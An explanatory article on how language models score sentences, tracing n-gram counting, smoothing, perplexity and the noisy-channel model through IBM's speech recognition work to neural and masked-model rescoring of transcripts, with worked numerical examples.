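# Language models as plausibility scorers, from speech recognition to general-purpose assistants

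## How a language model scores a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk", which gets a much higher probability than the same words in scrambled order. For decades, engineers used language models as one part of a larger system. A speech recogniser produced several possible transcripts of a recording, or a translation program several possible English versions of a French sentence, and the language model's probabilities helped to choose among them. Developers now train the same kind of model on far more text, then train it further on human ratings and checked answers, and the resulting model answers questions directly. The basic calculation has hardly changed, and for a short sentence anyone can do it by hand.

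### One word at a time

Counting how often a whole sentence occurs is a hopeless way to estimate its probability, because people keep producing sentences that nobody has written before. Even the entire web is too small a sample. The chain rule of probability gets round this by splitting the sentence into a series of next-word predictions:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

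The upright bar means "given". The rule holds for any sequence of events, not just words. A model that can assign a probability to the next word can therefore also assign one to a whole sentence. This means the same model can either rank sentences from another source or generate its own, one word at a time.

Suppose a model gives the words of a four-word sentence the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25, each based on the words before it. The product is 0.0025, or one in 400. At the same rate, the product for twenty words would be about one in ten trillion, and for several hundred words it would be smaller than the smallest positive number a computer can store. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms, the sentence's score is −2.30 − 1.61 − 0.69 − 1.39 = −5.99. Taking logarithms preserves order, so the most likely sentence still has the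 highest score, the one closest to zero. Each additional word lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage whatever their content.

### Counting, and what the counts miss

The chain rule doesn't specify how to estimate the next-word probabilities. Until neural networks took over, these estimates came mostly from counting word sequences in text. But a long sequence of preceding words has usually never occurred before, so there is nothing to count. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last few words. A bigram model uses one preceding word, a trigram model uses two, and both ignore everything earlier. The idea goes back to the mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and calculated how likely a vowel was after the preceding one or two letters.

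Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the method with 9,332 sentences that people put to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. Multiplying such probabilities gives 0.000031 for "I want English food" and about 0.00019, six times as much, for "I want Chinese food". Both sentences are good English. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley wanted to eat, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that some of these statistics are cultural rather than linguistic. A language model always scores a sentence by how usual it is in the text that supplied the counts. Random sentences that Jurafsky and Martin generated from a model of Shakespeare had almost no phrases in common with those from a model of the *Wall Street Journal*.

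Raw counts are a problem because most possible word sequences have a count of zero. Shakespeare's works run to 884,647 words with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different word pairs, so nearly all of them never occur. Even much larger samples miss many sequences. Rosenfeld (1994), in *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling*, counted the trigrams in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and then checked fresh text from the same newspaper. He found that 21% of the trigrams in the fresh text were new with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and 32% with a vocabulary of 20,000.

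A raw count gives any word sequence missing from the training text a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the text contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers", every sentence containing that phrase gets a probability of zero, and even a perfectly clear recording cannot help the recogniser. Jelinek, who had led IBM's speech recognition group, explained in his 2009 award talk, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, that the recogniser was bound to make an error whenever a speaker uttered a trigram with a zero count.

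The general name for the repair is smoothing. Adding one to every count is the obvious version, and it works badly, because there are so many zeros that they soak up most of the probability. In the restaurant data it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. Jelinek's group instead mixed three estimates, a method that goes by the name of linear interpolation:

P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁ w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

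Here f is a relative frequency in the training text. The first term uses the word's frequency after the two preceding words, the second its frequency after the one preceding word, and the third its frequency on its own. The weights λ are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture is still a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that the training text contains "the ruby" but never "ruby slippers", and that one word in 100,000 is "slippers". The first two terms are zero, and the third is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. Strong evidence from a recording can outweigh a probability this small, but not a probability of zero.

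To set the weights, engineers hold out some text from the counting and choose the values that give it the highest probability. The text used for counting would not work because trigram frequencies fit it best. All the weight would go to the trigram, and unseen trigrams would again get a probability of zero.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Comparing two language models requires a measure that does not depend on the length of the test text. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability per word. For the four-word sentence above, this is 5.99 / 4, or 1.50. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, e^1.50, or about 4.47, which is also the fourth root of 400. The model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four and a half equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures.

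Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities for three models on a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that uses only the frequencies of single words has a perplexity of 962, a bigram model 170 and a trigram model 109, so most of the reduction comes from the first word of context.

Rosenfeld warns that perplexities are comparable only for the same text and the same vocabulary, since a small vocabulary leaves out rare words that are hard to predict and so makes the perplexity misleadingly low. Perplexity also doesn't measure how well a model does its job. For instance, it ignores whether two words sound alike, which matters a good deal in speech recognition. Rosenfeld's best model had a perplexity 32% to 39% lower than the baseline, but when he connected it to Carnegie Mellon University's recogniser, the error rate fell by only 10% to 14%.

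Language models are also trained to minimise cross-entropy. Counting already did this implicitly for n-gram models, because relative frequencies give the training text the highest probability such a model can assign it, and therefore the lowest cross-entropy.

The measure comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a writer of English as a random source that emits one symbol after another, and set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He then used statistics alone to generate imitation English. Letters drawn at random were gibberish, but when each word was drawn according to how often it followed the previous word, the result included "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which makes sense for a few words at a time.

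In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tested how predictable real English is. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each guess. One subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 symbols. Shannon argued that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. From the number of guesses, he calculated that the next letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters, compared with 4.76 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The samples were small and the main series came from a single book, and he acknowledged considerable sampling error.

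Neural networks later replaced the tables of counts. The tables grow exponentially with the length of the context, and the counts for one word don't help estimate probabilities for other words used in similar ways. Neural networks still compute the probability of the next word, or more precisely the next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far.

Shannon's range has held up well. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) remark that developers train large language models on essentially the same task as his guessing game. When they had four such models play it with 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. The models kept improving up to roughly 10,000 characters, whereas Shannon had thought predictability levelled off at about 100. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan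 and colleagues (2026) measured a larger model on 925 Reddit stories and found a cross-entropy of 2.56 per token (in natural logarithms), which is a perplexity of about 13. At three or four characters per token, that is close to one bit per character.

### Recovering a text from a signal

A language model cannot transcribe speech on its own, because its highest-scoring sentence is the same whatever the speaker said. It needs a second component that takes in the signal, and the standard way to combine the two uses another of Shannon's ideas, the noisy channel. This approach treats the signal (a recording, a misspelt word, a sentence in French) as a distorted version of a hidden text, and the goal is to recover that text.

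Write S for the signal and W for a candidate text. The aim is to find the W with the highest P(W | S). The probability that W and S occur together can be split in either order, so P(W | S) × P(S) = P(S | W) × P(W). Dividing both sides by P(S) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(W | S) = P(S | W) × P(W) / P(S)

The signal S is the same for every candidate, so P(S) cannot affect which one is chosen. The noisy-channel rule is therefore to choose the W that maximises P(S | W) × P(W), or equivalently log P(S | W) + log P(W). The language model gives P(W), and the channel model gives P(S | W), which measures how well the candidate text would explain the signal. In speech recognition, the channel model is called the acoustic model. According to Jelinek, the terms "acoustic model", "language model" and "perplexity" all originated at IBM.

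Spelling correction shows how the two divide the labour. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the typing error "acress". The channel model comes from tables of common slips, and the language model, to begin with, is just the frequency of each word. These are three of the six candidates:

| Intended word | Chance of typing "acress" instead | Frequency of the word | Product, in billionths |
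|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| access | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

Suppose a spelling corrector has to decide whether "acress", in the phrase "versatile acress whose", was meant to be "actress" or "across". Leaving the "t" out of "actress" is about 13 times as likely as typing "e" for the "o" in "across", but "across" is about 13 times as common a word. Combining these probabilities gives "across" a slightly higher score, although the correct word is "actress". A bigram model fixes the mistake because "whose" is about 170 times as likely after "actress" as after "across". This changes only the language model's estimate of what people usually write, while the channel model's estimate of how likely each typo is stays the same.

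*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) describes the same arrangement for French and English. Its language model gives a high probability to well-formed English sentences "regardless of their connection to the French". A fluent English sentence on the wrong subject would therefore get an excellent language-model score, and only the other factor, the channel model, would lower its overall score.

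A weakness of this arrangement is that a word's likelihood in context can outweigh the evidence of what the writer typed. Suppose someone types "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, and the channel model in Jurafsky and Martin's example assumes a 95% chance that a writer who means it will type it correctly. But "the" is so much more common after "two of" that its combined score is about 35 times higher. The correction to "the" is usually right, but it introduces an error when the writer did mean "thew". Jurafsky and Martin note that simple spelling correctors of this kind tend to replace correct but rare words, including names, with more common ones. Google's corrector guarded against this by changing a word only when the alternative's score was higher by more than a set margin.

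### Three meanings of "plausible"

A language model's score measures how plausible a sentence is only in the sense of how likely it is as text. "Plausible" can also mean that a reader would find the sentence believable or that it is probably true, but the score does not measure either of these.

Likely text is not always believable. "Once upon a time there was a dragon" is a very likely string of words, but no adult believes it. "The meeting has moved to room 418" is believable, even though hundreds of other numbers were at least as likely to come next. Believability also depends on the reader. A wrong date in a well-written biography will convince most people but not a specialist.

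A language model's score for a sentence differs from the likelihood that the sentence is true, partly for mathematical reasons. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so one string can gain probability only if others lose it, whereas millions of statements can all be almost certainly true at once. A long, accurate sentence has a tiny probability as text because it is long, and rewording it changes its score even if the meaning stays the same. The score may still correlate with truth where writers state a fact correctly more often than they get it wrong, though how far training on text exploits this is a separate question.

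In IBM's first speech experiments, people read out sentences from a small artificial grammar, including "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Because the grammar had generated the sentences, the researchers knew the exact probability of each one and could use the grammar as the language model. No other model could have had a lower cross-entropy on that source, but almost every sentence the grammar scored highly was nonsense.

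## Choosing between transcripts of speech

IBM started working on speech recognition in 1972, partly because it was worried about future sales. According to Jelinek, people in the company feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer, and someone suggested speech recognition as a task that would use a lot of computing time. Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell University, took charge of the new group late that summer. The group treated speech as a noisy-channel problem from the start, so it needed a language model as well as an acoustic model.

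### From an artificial grammar to office letters

The nonsense sentence about the radio and the capitol came from the group's first task, which used an artificial grammar called New Raleigh. The grammar was a network of states. To produce a sentence, a program started at the first state, picked an outgoing transition at random, picked a word at random from that transition's list, and repeated this until it reached the final state. The recogniser had to identify which of the grammar's sentences someone had read aloud in a recording. The task's perplexity was about 7.

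The group coined the term "perplexity" partly in reaction to a rival measure. In 1971 ARPA, the US military's research agency, had started a six-year programme on speech understanding. Its participants described the difficulty of a task by the "branching factor", the arithmetic mean of the number of possible next words. Jelinek calls this a false measure. If half the steps in a grammar offer 99 equally likely words and the other half only one, the branching factor is 50, but the perplexity is about 10 because half the words are certain. ARPA's test sentences were sensible questions about ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?", but their perplexity was only 2.

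Most of the ARPA systems matched recordings against stored templates and relied on hand-written rules. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014), a study group had recommended in 1971 that recognisers draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Hearsay, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had semi-autonomous modules that each specialised in one area and exchanged results. Dragon, which James and Janet Baker built as graduate students at the same university, instead put all the levels into one large probabilistic model and searched it for the best overall path. The line between rules and statistics was evidently blurred, even to people who were there. Jelinek calls Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, the best of the systems with templates and rules, while Huang, Baker and Reddy group it with Dragon because it also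 searched for the best overall path.

Mohri explains in *Comments on Jelinek* that a grammar for written language often serves to exclude sentences altogether. But speech is so noisy that any sentence could in principle be the source of a given recording, so a recogniser needs a language model that makes sentences more or less probable without forbidding any.

In about 1978 the IBM group switched from artificial grammars to real sentences from the company's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It named the new system Tangora, after a typist who had averaged 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. To keep the task manageable, the group had speakers pause after every word and trained a separate acoustic model for each speaker. The language model was now much harder to build because nobody knew the true probabilities of sentences in office letters. Stan Petrick, a linguist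 in the group, said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group counted trigrams instead, as the computer designer John Cocke had suggested. Its members thought this was crude and remained sure that a grammatical approach would do better. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that many linguists and artificial intelligence researchers also doubted that such a simple model could represent language.

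By 1987 Tangora had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and ran on a personal computer with added signal processors. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) reports that it had no difficulty transcribing "Twenty two people are too many to speak to." Because "two", "too" and "to" sound identical, Tangora chose between them purely on how often each spelling occurred in similar contexts.

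### From candidates to a transcript

Tangora applied its language model during the search. A quick acoustic comparison proposed candidate words for each stretch of sound, the language model scored them, and a more detailed acoustic comparison helped determine which partial sentences the search kept. Later words can change the probability of earlier ones, so the program usually finalised a word only after tentatively recognising the next two. During the resulting delay of about two seconds, the screen showed the current best guess in dim text.

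Many later systems split the work into two passes. The first pass uses the acoustic model and a fairly simple language model to discard almost all possible word sequences. It leaves either a list of candidates, which might hold the hundred best transcripts, or a lattice. A lattice is a network in which transcripts share the words they have in common. If a recording has ten places where any of three words would fit, a lattice needs only 30 words to represent 59,049 transcripts. In the second pass, a better but slower language model rescores the remaining transcripts. Rescoring can't recover a correct transcript that the first pass discarded.

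The speech researcher Ciprian Chelba gives the usual scoring rule in a comment of January 2013 on Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every candidate, it is:

total = acoustic score + λ × language-model score − p × number of words

Here λ is the language-model weight and p is the word-insertion penalty. Both scores are logarithms, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

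The standard illustration, which appears in Microsoft's *Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* (2004), is that "recognize speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "wreck a nice beach" fits the recording slightly better and has an acoustic score of −100, against −102 for "recognize speech". The language model gives "wreck a nice beach" −14 and "recognize speech" −8. With no insertion penalty, the totals at different weights are:

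| Language-model weight | Total for "wreck a nice beach" | Total for "recognize speech" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −102 | wreck a nice beach |
| 0.2 | −102.8 | −103.6 | wreck a nice beach |
| 1 | −114 | −110 | recognize speech |
| 10 | −240 | −182 | recognize speech |

"Recognize speech" is 2 points behind on the acoustic score and 6 points ahead on the language-model score, so it wins whenever 6λ is greater than 2, that is, when the weight λ is above one third.

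The insertion penalty discourages a recogniser from breaking one long word into several short ones, which may happen because short words can fit almost any scrap of sound. A penalty of 0.5 per word takes 2 points from "wreck a nice beach" and only 1 from "recognize speech", so "recognize speech" wins at a language-model weight of one sixth instead of one third. The penalty and the weight interact, because every extra word also lowers the language-model score and a large weight magnifies this effect. If the recogniser starts leaving out words, the best penalty may be negative, which gives a bonus for each word. Daniel Povey, who works on the Kaldi speech toolkit, advises in *LM weight* (Povey, 2015) that wrongly inserted words should normally be a third to a half as common as wrongly omitted ones. He adds that if there are too many insertions, the system may be using the language-model weight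 to compensate.

Engineers choose the weight and penalty by running the recogniser on held-out recordings with known transcripts, trying many combinations, and keeping the one with the lowest word error rate. The word error rate is the number of words wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words spoken. The lecture slides *The Big Picture/Language Modeling* (Ramabhadran, Picheny and Chen, 2009) give the example of "the dog is here now" transcribed as "the uh bog is now". The recogniser inserted "uh", substituted "bog" for "dog" and dropped "here", which makes three errors in five words, or 60%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

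Standard software handles most of these steps. Stolcke's *SRILM* describes a toolkit that can rescore candidate lists and lattices and search for the best weights. The toolkit can also pick the transcript with the fewest expected word errors, which is not always the one with the highest total score.

### Why Bayes' theorem is not enough

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two probabilities without a weight, which amounts to setting λ to 1. In practice, Ramabhadran and colleagues put the weight between 10 and 20. In their example of continuous spoken digits, the word error rate was 13.1% without a language model, 12.0% with one at a weight of 1, and 8.9% at a weight of 10.

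Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if both models give accurate ones, and acoustic models of this kind did not. The program divides a recording into frames, typically a hundred per second, and the acoustic model treats neighbouring frames within the same part of a word as independent evidence. But the mouth moves slowly compared with the frame rate, so these frames are nearly the same. Suppose ten successive frames are almost identical and each favours one word over another by 2 to 1. Together they should favour that word by not much more than 2 to 1, but the acoustic model multiplies the ten ratios together and gets 1,024 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the candidates' acoustic scores is about ten times too large. Multiplying the language-model score by 10 restores the balance, just as dividing the acoustic score by 10 would.

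Ramabhadran and colleagues offer a second theory, that acoustic scores are noisier than language-model scores. In the digits task, a typical acoustic score is around −1,000 and a typical language-model score around −20, because the acoustic score adds up many more terms, each with its own error. A difference of a few points between two acoustic scores may therefore be due to chance, while the same difference between two language-model scores is usually meaningful.

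On Language Log, the speech researcher Vincent Vanhoucke found it shocking that recognisers "trust" the language model 12 to 16 times more than the acoustic model. That overstates the difference in trust if the acoustic scores are inflated, because most of the weight then only cancels the inflation. Vanhoucke also reports that big improvements in acoustic modelling lowered the best language-model weight by about 2 points, as both theories would predict.

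### How well perplexity predicts errors

Testing a language model inside a recogniser is slow, but measuring its perplexity requires only text, so developers wanted to know to what extent lower perplexity meant fewer errors. In an experiment reported on Language Log, Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen changed only the language model and kept the acoustic model fixed. The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and used only the newspaper's 5,000 most common words.

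| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (all words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |
| Single-word frequencies | 742 | 32.8% |
| Bigram | 110 | 7.4% |
| Trigram | 58 | 5.1% |

The 69.2% figure depends partly on the settings. When every word is equally likely, the language model subtracts the same amount from the score for each word, as an insertion penalty does, so a different weight could change the result. Language Log later added that the weight and the penalty made the experiment a poor way to compare machines with people. The general trend is still clear despite these problems.

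Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, list Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) among the studies that found such a correlation, mostly with n-gram models. Klakow and Peters (2002) studied it systematically and found a roughly straight line when they plotted the logarithm of the word error rate against the logarithm of the perplexity:

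log(word error rate) = α × log(perplexity) + β

The slope α determines how much the word error rate falls when perplexity falls. Halving the perplexity multiplies the word error rate by ½ to the power α, so with a slope of 0.3 it removes about 19% of the errors. Rosenfeld's results at Carnegie Mellon imply a slope of roughly this size.

Zeineldeen and colleagues tested whether the logarithms of perplexity and error rate still follow a straight line for modern recognisers, and found that the slope changes. On audiobook recordings, the slope was 0.267 up to a perplexity of 50 and 0.092 above it, so halving the perplexity removed about 17% of the errors when the language model was already good but only about 6% when it was weak. On Spanish recordings, which included call-centre conversations, even the steeper part of the line had a slope of 0.046, or about 3% fewer errors for each halving. The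 Spanish gain was probably smaller because the language model had learned from less new text relative to the transcripts used to train the recogniser. It had about six times as many words as those transcripts, compared with about 80 times for the audiobooks.

The line can also mislead when two models have similar perplexities. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) built two models with the same perplexity, 134.4, for transcribing broadcast news, but one had a word error rate of 37.9% and the other 39.3%. The two models assigned almost the same spread of probabilities to the words the speakers had actually said, so Clarkson and Robinson concluded that the difference must lie in the probabilities of the wrong words, which perplexity ignores. For example, suppose two models both give the correct word a probability of 0.1. If one spreads the remaining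 0.9 over thousands of words that sound nothing like it, and the other puts 0.8 on a single word that sounds the same, their perplexities are equal, but the second model will cause far more errors.

Across 50 language models, Clarkson and Robinson found a correlation of more than 0.95 between perplexity and word error rate. This seems to conflict with *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006), which treats their poor correlation as well known. The disagreement is probably partly due to differences in the models people compare. In *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999) note that perplexity tracks errors well for simple n-gram models but reportedly does so poorly for more complicated ones. Perplexity can also correlate strongly with word error rate across a wide range of models and still be a poor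 guide to choosing between the best two, which is the choice a developer usually faces.

Comparisons between different kinds of speech are even less reliable. In ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a table from around 2000, broadcast news has a perplexity of 200 to 250 and a word error rate of 20%. Conversational speech has a lower perplexity (100 to 150) but a higher error rate (30%). According to the accompanying note, the most important factor is usually whether highly probable, interchangeable words sound alike.

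Zeineldeen and colleagues also made one language model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing the ranking of the possible next words. Perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, but the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. They retuned the language-model weight each time, which largely cancelled the change because making all the probabilities more extreme is much like raising the weight.

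### When a common phrase replaces a rare one

If someone really says "wreck a nice beach", the recogniser will write "recognize speech" at any weight above one third. This kind of error is more common with names. Suppose a speaker says "I spoke to Ewan Tuesday", the recogniser writes "I spoke to you on Tuesday", and the correct transcript is 40 points ahead on the acoustic score and 5 points behind on the language-model score. With a weight of 12, the correct transcript loses by 20 points, and it would win only at a weight below 8. Lowering the weight to fix this error would bring back errors in many other sentences. Tuning minimises the total number of errors on the held-out speech, and "you on Tuesday" is correct far more often than "Ewan Tuesday".

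The language model has the most influence when the sound gives little information. Zeineldeen and colleagues restricted a recogniser to 0.3 seconds of audio at a time, which raised its word error rate from 5% to 41%. Adding a language model then removed 56% of the errors, compared with 22% when the recogniser had the whole recording. The benefit is large on average, but a rare name is even less likely to be transcribed correctly when the recording is poor.

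A recognizer cannot output a name that is missing from its vocabulary. Averbuch and colleagues tested the effect of missing words by giving the 5,000-word Tangora recognizer sentences containing 1,698 words, 106 of them outside its vocabulary. Those 106 words guaranteed an error rate of at least 6.2%. With Tangora's usual error rate on the rest, the total should have been about 9%, but it was 10.2%. The difference is about 20 extra errors in words that Tangora did know, probably because each wrong word became part of the context for the next two, "derailing" the language model.

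A larger vocabulary helps, but it also contains more words that sound alike. For this reason, the error rate rose by 0.7 percentage points when Averbuch and colleagues ran the 20,000-word Tangora on sentences that needed only the smaller vocabulary. A larger vocabulary also doesn't help with familiar words in unfamiliar combinations. *Error-responsive modifications to speech recognizers* (Chase, Rosenfeld and Ward, 1994) found that word sequences absent from the training text significantly affected recognition. Which combinations are unfamiliar depends on that text. Microsoft notes that language models built from newspapers and broadcasts have little to do with how a particular person talks and are very brittle when moved from one domain to another.

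These errors are hard to spot from the transcript alone. "I spoke to you on Tuesday" is a good sentence, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. The overall word error rate isn't much help either, since it counts a lost name the same as "a" in place of "the". An engineer who suspects the problem can take recordings with known transcripts and count the errors on names separately.

The next step is to find the cause of each error. If the word is in the vocabulary, the engineer scores the correct transcript with the same two models and compares its scores with those of the recogniser's output. If the correct transcript has the higher total, the search must have discarded it too early. Zeineldeen and colleagues checked for such search errors and found that they added only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. If the correct transcript has a higher acoustic score but a lower total, as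 with Ewan, this suggests a fault in the language model or its weight. If its acoustic score is lower too, the acoustic model is at least partly responsible. Chase (1997) automated this kind of diagnosis in *Error-Responsive Feedback Mechanisms for Speech Recognizers*, sorting errors into categories, some of which the recogniser could use to adapt itself.

New recordings have no correct transcript to compare with. A simple check is to rerun the recogniser with a lower language-model weight and listen to the passages where the transcript changes, because the choice of words there depended on the language model. Chase's thesis also covers statistical models that use measurements from inside the recogniser to estimate whether a word is likely to be wrong.

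Tangora relied partly on its users to handle words missing from its vocabulary. Saying "Spellmode" restricted the recogniser to letters, digits and punctuation so that the user could spell out a name, and the Add Word feature added a new word to that person's vocabulary after the user said it once. Later dictation programs learned new names during use. In 2014, Huang, Baker and Reddy still considered learning new words an unsolved problem, because a model built from one or a few examples of a word is quite different from one built from a lot of data.

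## Rescoring speech with neural and large language models

In 2010, the language model in a typical speech recogniser was still a table of n-gram counts. *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) used a small neural network instead. The network processes a sentence one word at a time. At each step it combines the new word with the hidden layer from the previous step, a set of 30 to 500 numbers, and computes a probability for every possible next word. The hidden layer can retain some information about much earlier words, whereas a 5-gram model uses only the last four.

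Mikolov and colleagues rescored lists of 100 candidate transcripts of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Combining three neural networks with a 5-gram model cut the perplexity from 221 to 121 and the word error rate by 18%, from 13.5% to 11.1%. A slope of 0.3 between the logarithms of perplexity and error rate would predict about the same reduction in errors. All the models were trained on the same 6.4 million words. On recordings of meetings, the error rate fell by only 5%, from 24.1% to 22.8%, but there the n-gram model was trained on more than a billion words and the networks on 5.4 million. Training the most complex networks took several weeks.

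Neural rescoring helps more with some kinds of error than others. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested it on French broadcasts with an older type of recogniser that has a separate language model. The word error rate fell from 15.45% to 13.24%, a reduction of 14%, but two measures of the difference in meaning between a transcript and the original fell by only 8% and 9%. Proper names and numbers improved less than verbs and adjectives. Some transcripts got worse, and these contained 1.23 times as many signs of spontaneous speech, such as broken-off words. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues suspect a mismatch between spontaneous speech and the text the language models were trained on.

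### Scoring during the search or afterwards

A neural network's longer memory makes it awkward to use during the search. If two partial transcripts end in the same two words, a trigram model gives them the same probabilities for everything that follows, so the search can drop the one with the lower score. A recurrent network's predictions depend on the whole sentence so far, so the search has to keep both. *Audio-attention discriminative language model for ASR rescoring* (2019) gives this as the reason most applications used such networks only to rescore the output of a first pass.

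A trigram model may discard the correct transcript before a neural network can rescore it in the second pass. *Applying GPGPU to Recurrent Neural Network Language Model based Fast Network Search* (2020) found that using the network during the search gave fewer errors than rescoring a finished list of 1,000 candidates. Recognition initially took more than ten times as long as the recording, but storing and reusing earlier calculations brought it well below the recording's length.

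Many recognisers are now single neural networks that go directly from sound to text. Engineers can still add a language model to the search, a method called shallow fusion. Each possible next token gets the score:

log P(token | audio) + λ × log P(token | text so far)

The recogniser supplies the first term, the language model supplies the second, and λ is the language-model weight. A language model used during the search has to run every time the search extends a partial transcript, so a large one slows recognition down. Rescoring a finished list needs only one language-model score per candidate.

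A finished list also allows the use of masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. To score a sentence, a program hides its words one at a time and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct words. The sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood. It isn't the logarithm of the sentence's probability, because the chain rule requires each prediction to use only the words before it. In "hocus pocus", each word makes the other almost certain, so the phrase gets a score close to zero even though it is rare. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) reports that earlier work found this score tracks people's judgements of grammaticality better than ordinary language-model scores.

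### Choosing the lowest expected error

The candidate with the highest probability is the most likely to be completely correct. But word error rate measures errors in individual words, so a different candidate may be the better choice. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the candidate with the lowest expected error. To calculate this for a candidate, the program counts the errors it would contain if each of the other candidates were the correct transcript, then adds up the counts, weighting each by that other candidate's probability.

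Suppose a recogniser offers three transcripts, with invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability | Expected word errors |
|---|---|---|
| I can't see the boat | 0.40 | 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.80 |
| I can see a goat | 0.35 | 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.45 |
| I can see a coat | 0.25 | 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.55 |

"I can't see the boat" has the highest probability, but the other two candidates each differ from it by three words and from each other by one. Minimum Bayes risk therefore picks "I can see a goat". This sentence is more likely to contain an error (65% against 60%), but it has fewer errors on average. Translation programs use the same rule.

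### What an outside language model adds

Novosad tested whether a separate language model still helps a recogniser that is a single neural network. The recogniser has 22 million parameters and uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which predicts a token for each moment of the recording independently of the neighbouring predictions. Taking the most probable token at each moment, the simplest way to get a transcript, gave a word error rate of 6.02% on a development set of difficult audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection.

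Novosad then drew 16 candidates per recording and tried eleven ways of choosing a better one, nearly all based on information already inside the recogniser. They included minimum Bayes risk with the recogniser's probabilities, repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, and a small extra network that predicted errors from the recogniser's internal representations. None gave a statistically significant improvement, and the best reached 5.99%.

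The method that worked used RoBERTa, a masked language model trained on 160 gigabytes of English text. RoBERTa scored each candidate, Novosad turned the scores into weights, and minimum Bayes risk picked the candidate with the fewest expected character errors. With the same 16 candidates, this cut the word error rate to 5.79%. With 128 candidates, the results on the development set were:

| Way of choosing the transcript | Word error rate |
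|---|---|
| Most probable token at each moment | 6.02% |
| Highest RoBERTa score | 9.75% |
| Highest combined score from RoBERTa and the recogniser | 5.89% |
| Minimum Bayes risk with RoBERTa's weights | 5.53% |
| Best candidate on the list | 3.53% |

The candidate that RoBERTa scores highest is often a fluent sentence that the speaker didn't say, so choosing by RoBERTa's score alone is much worse than not using it. About 73% of the reduction in error rate from 6.02% to 5.53% came from minimum Bayes risk, and the rest from adding RoBERTa's score to the recogniser's. But minimum Bayes risk didn't help when it used only the recogniser's probabilities, so its gain also depended on RoBERTa's score.

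Novosad divided RoBERTa's scores by 10 before converting them to weights. Otherwise, a candidate 10 points ahead of its rival would get about 22,000 times the weight, and minimum Bayes risk would nearly always pick the candidate RoBERTa scored highest. Dividing by 10 reduces the ratio to 2.7, so the other candidates also influence the choice. Since they all come from the recogniser, they tend to agree on the words that were clear in the recording.

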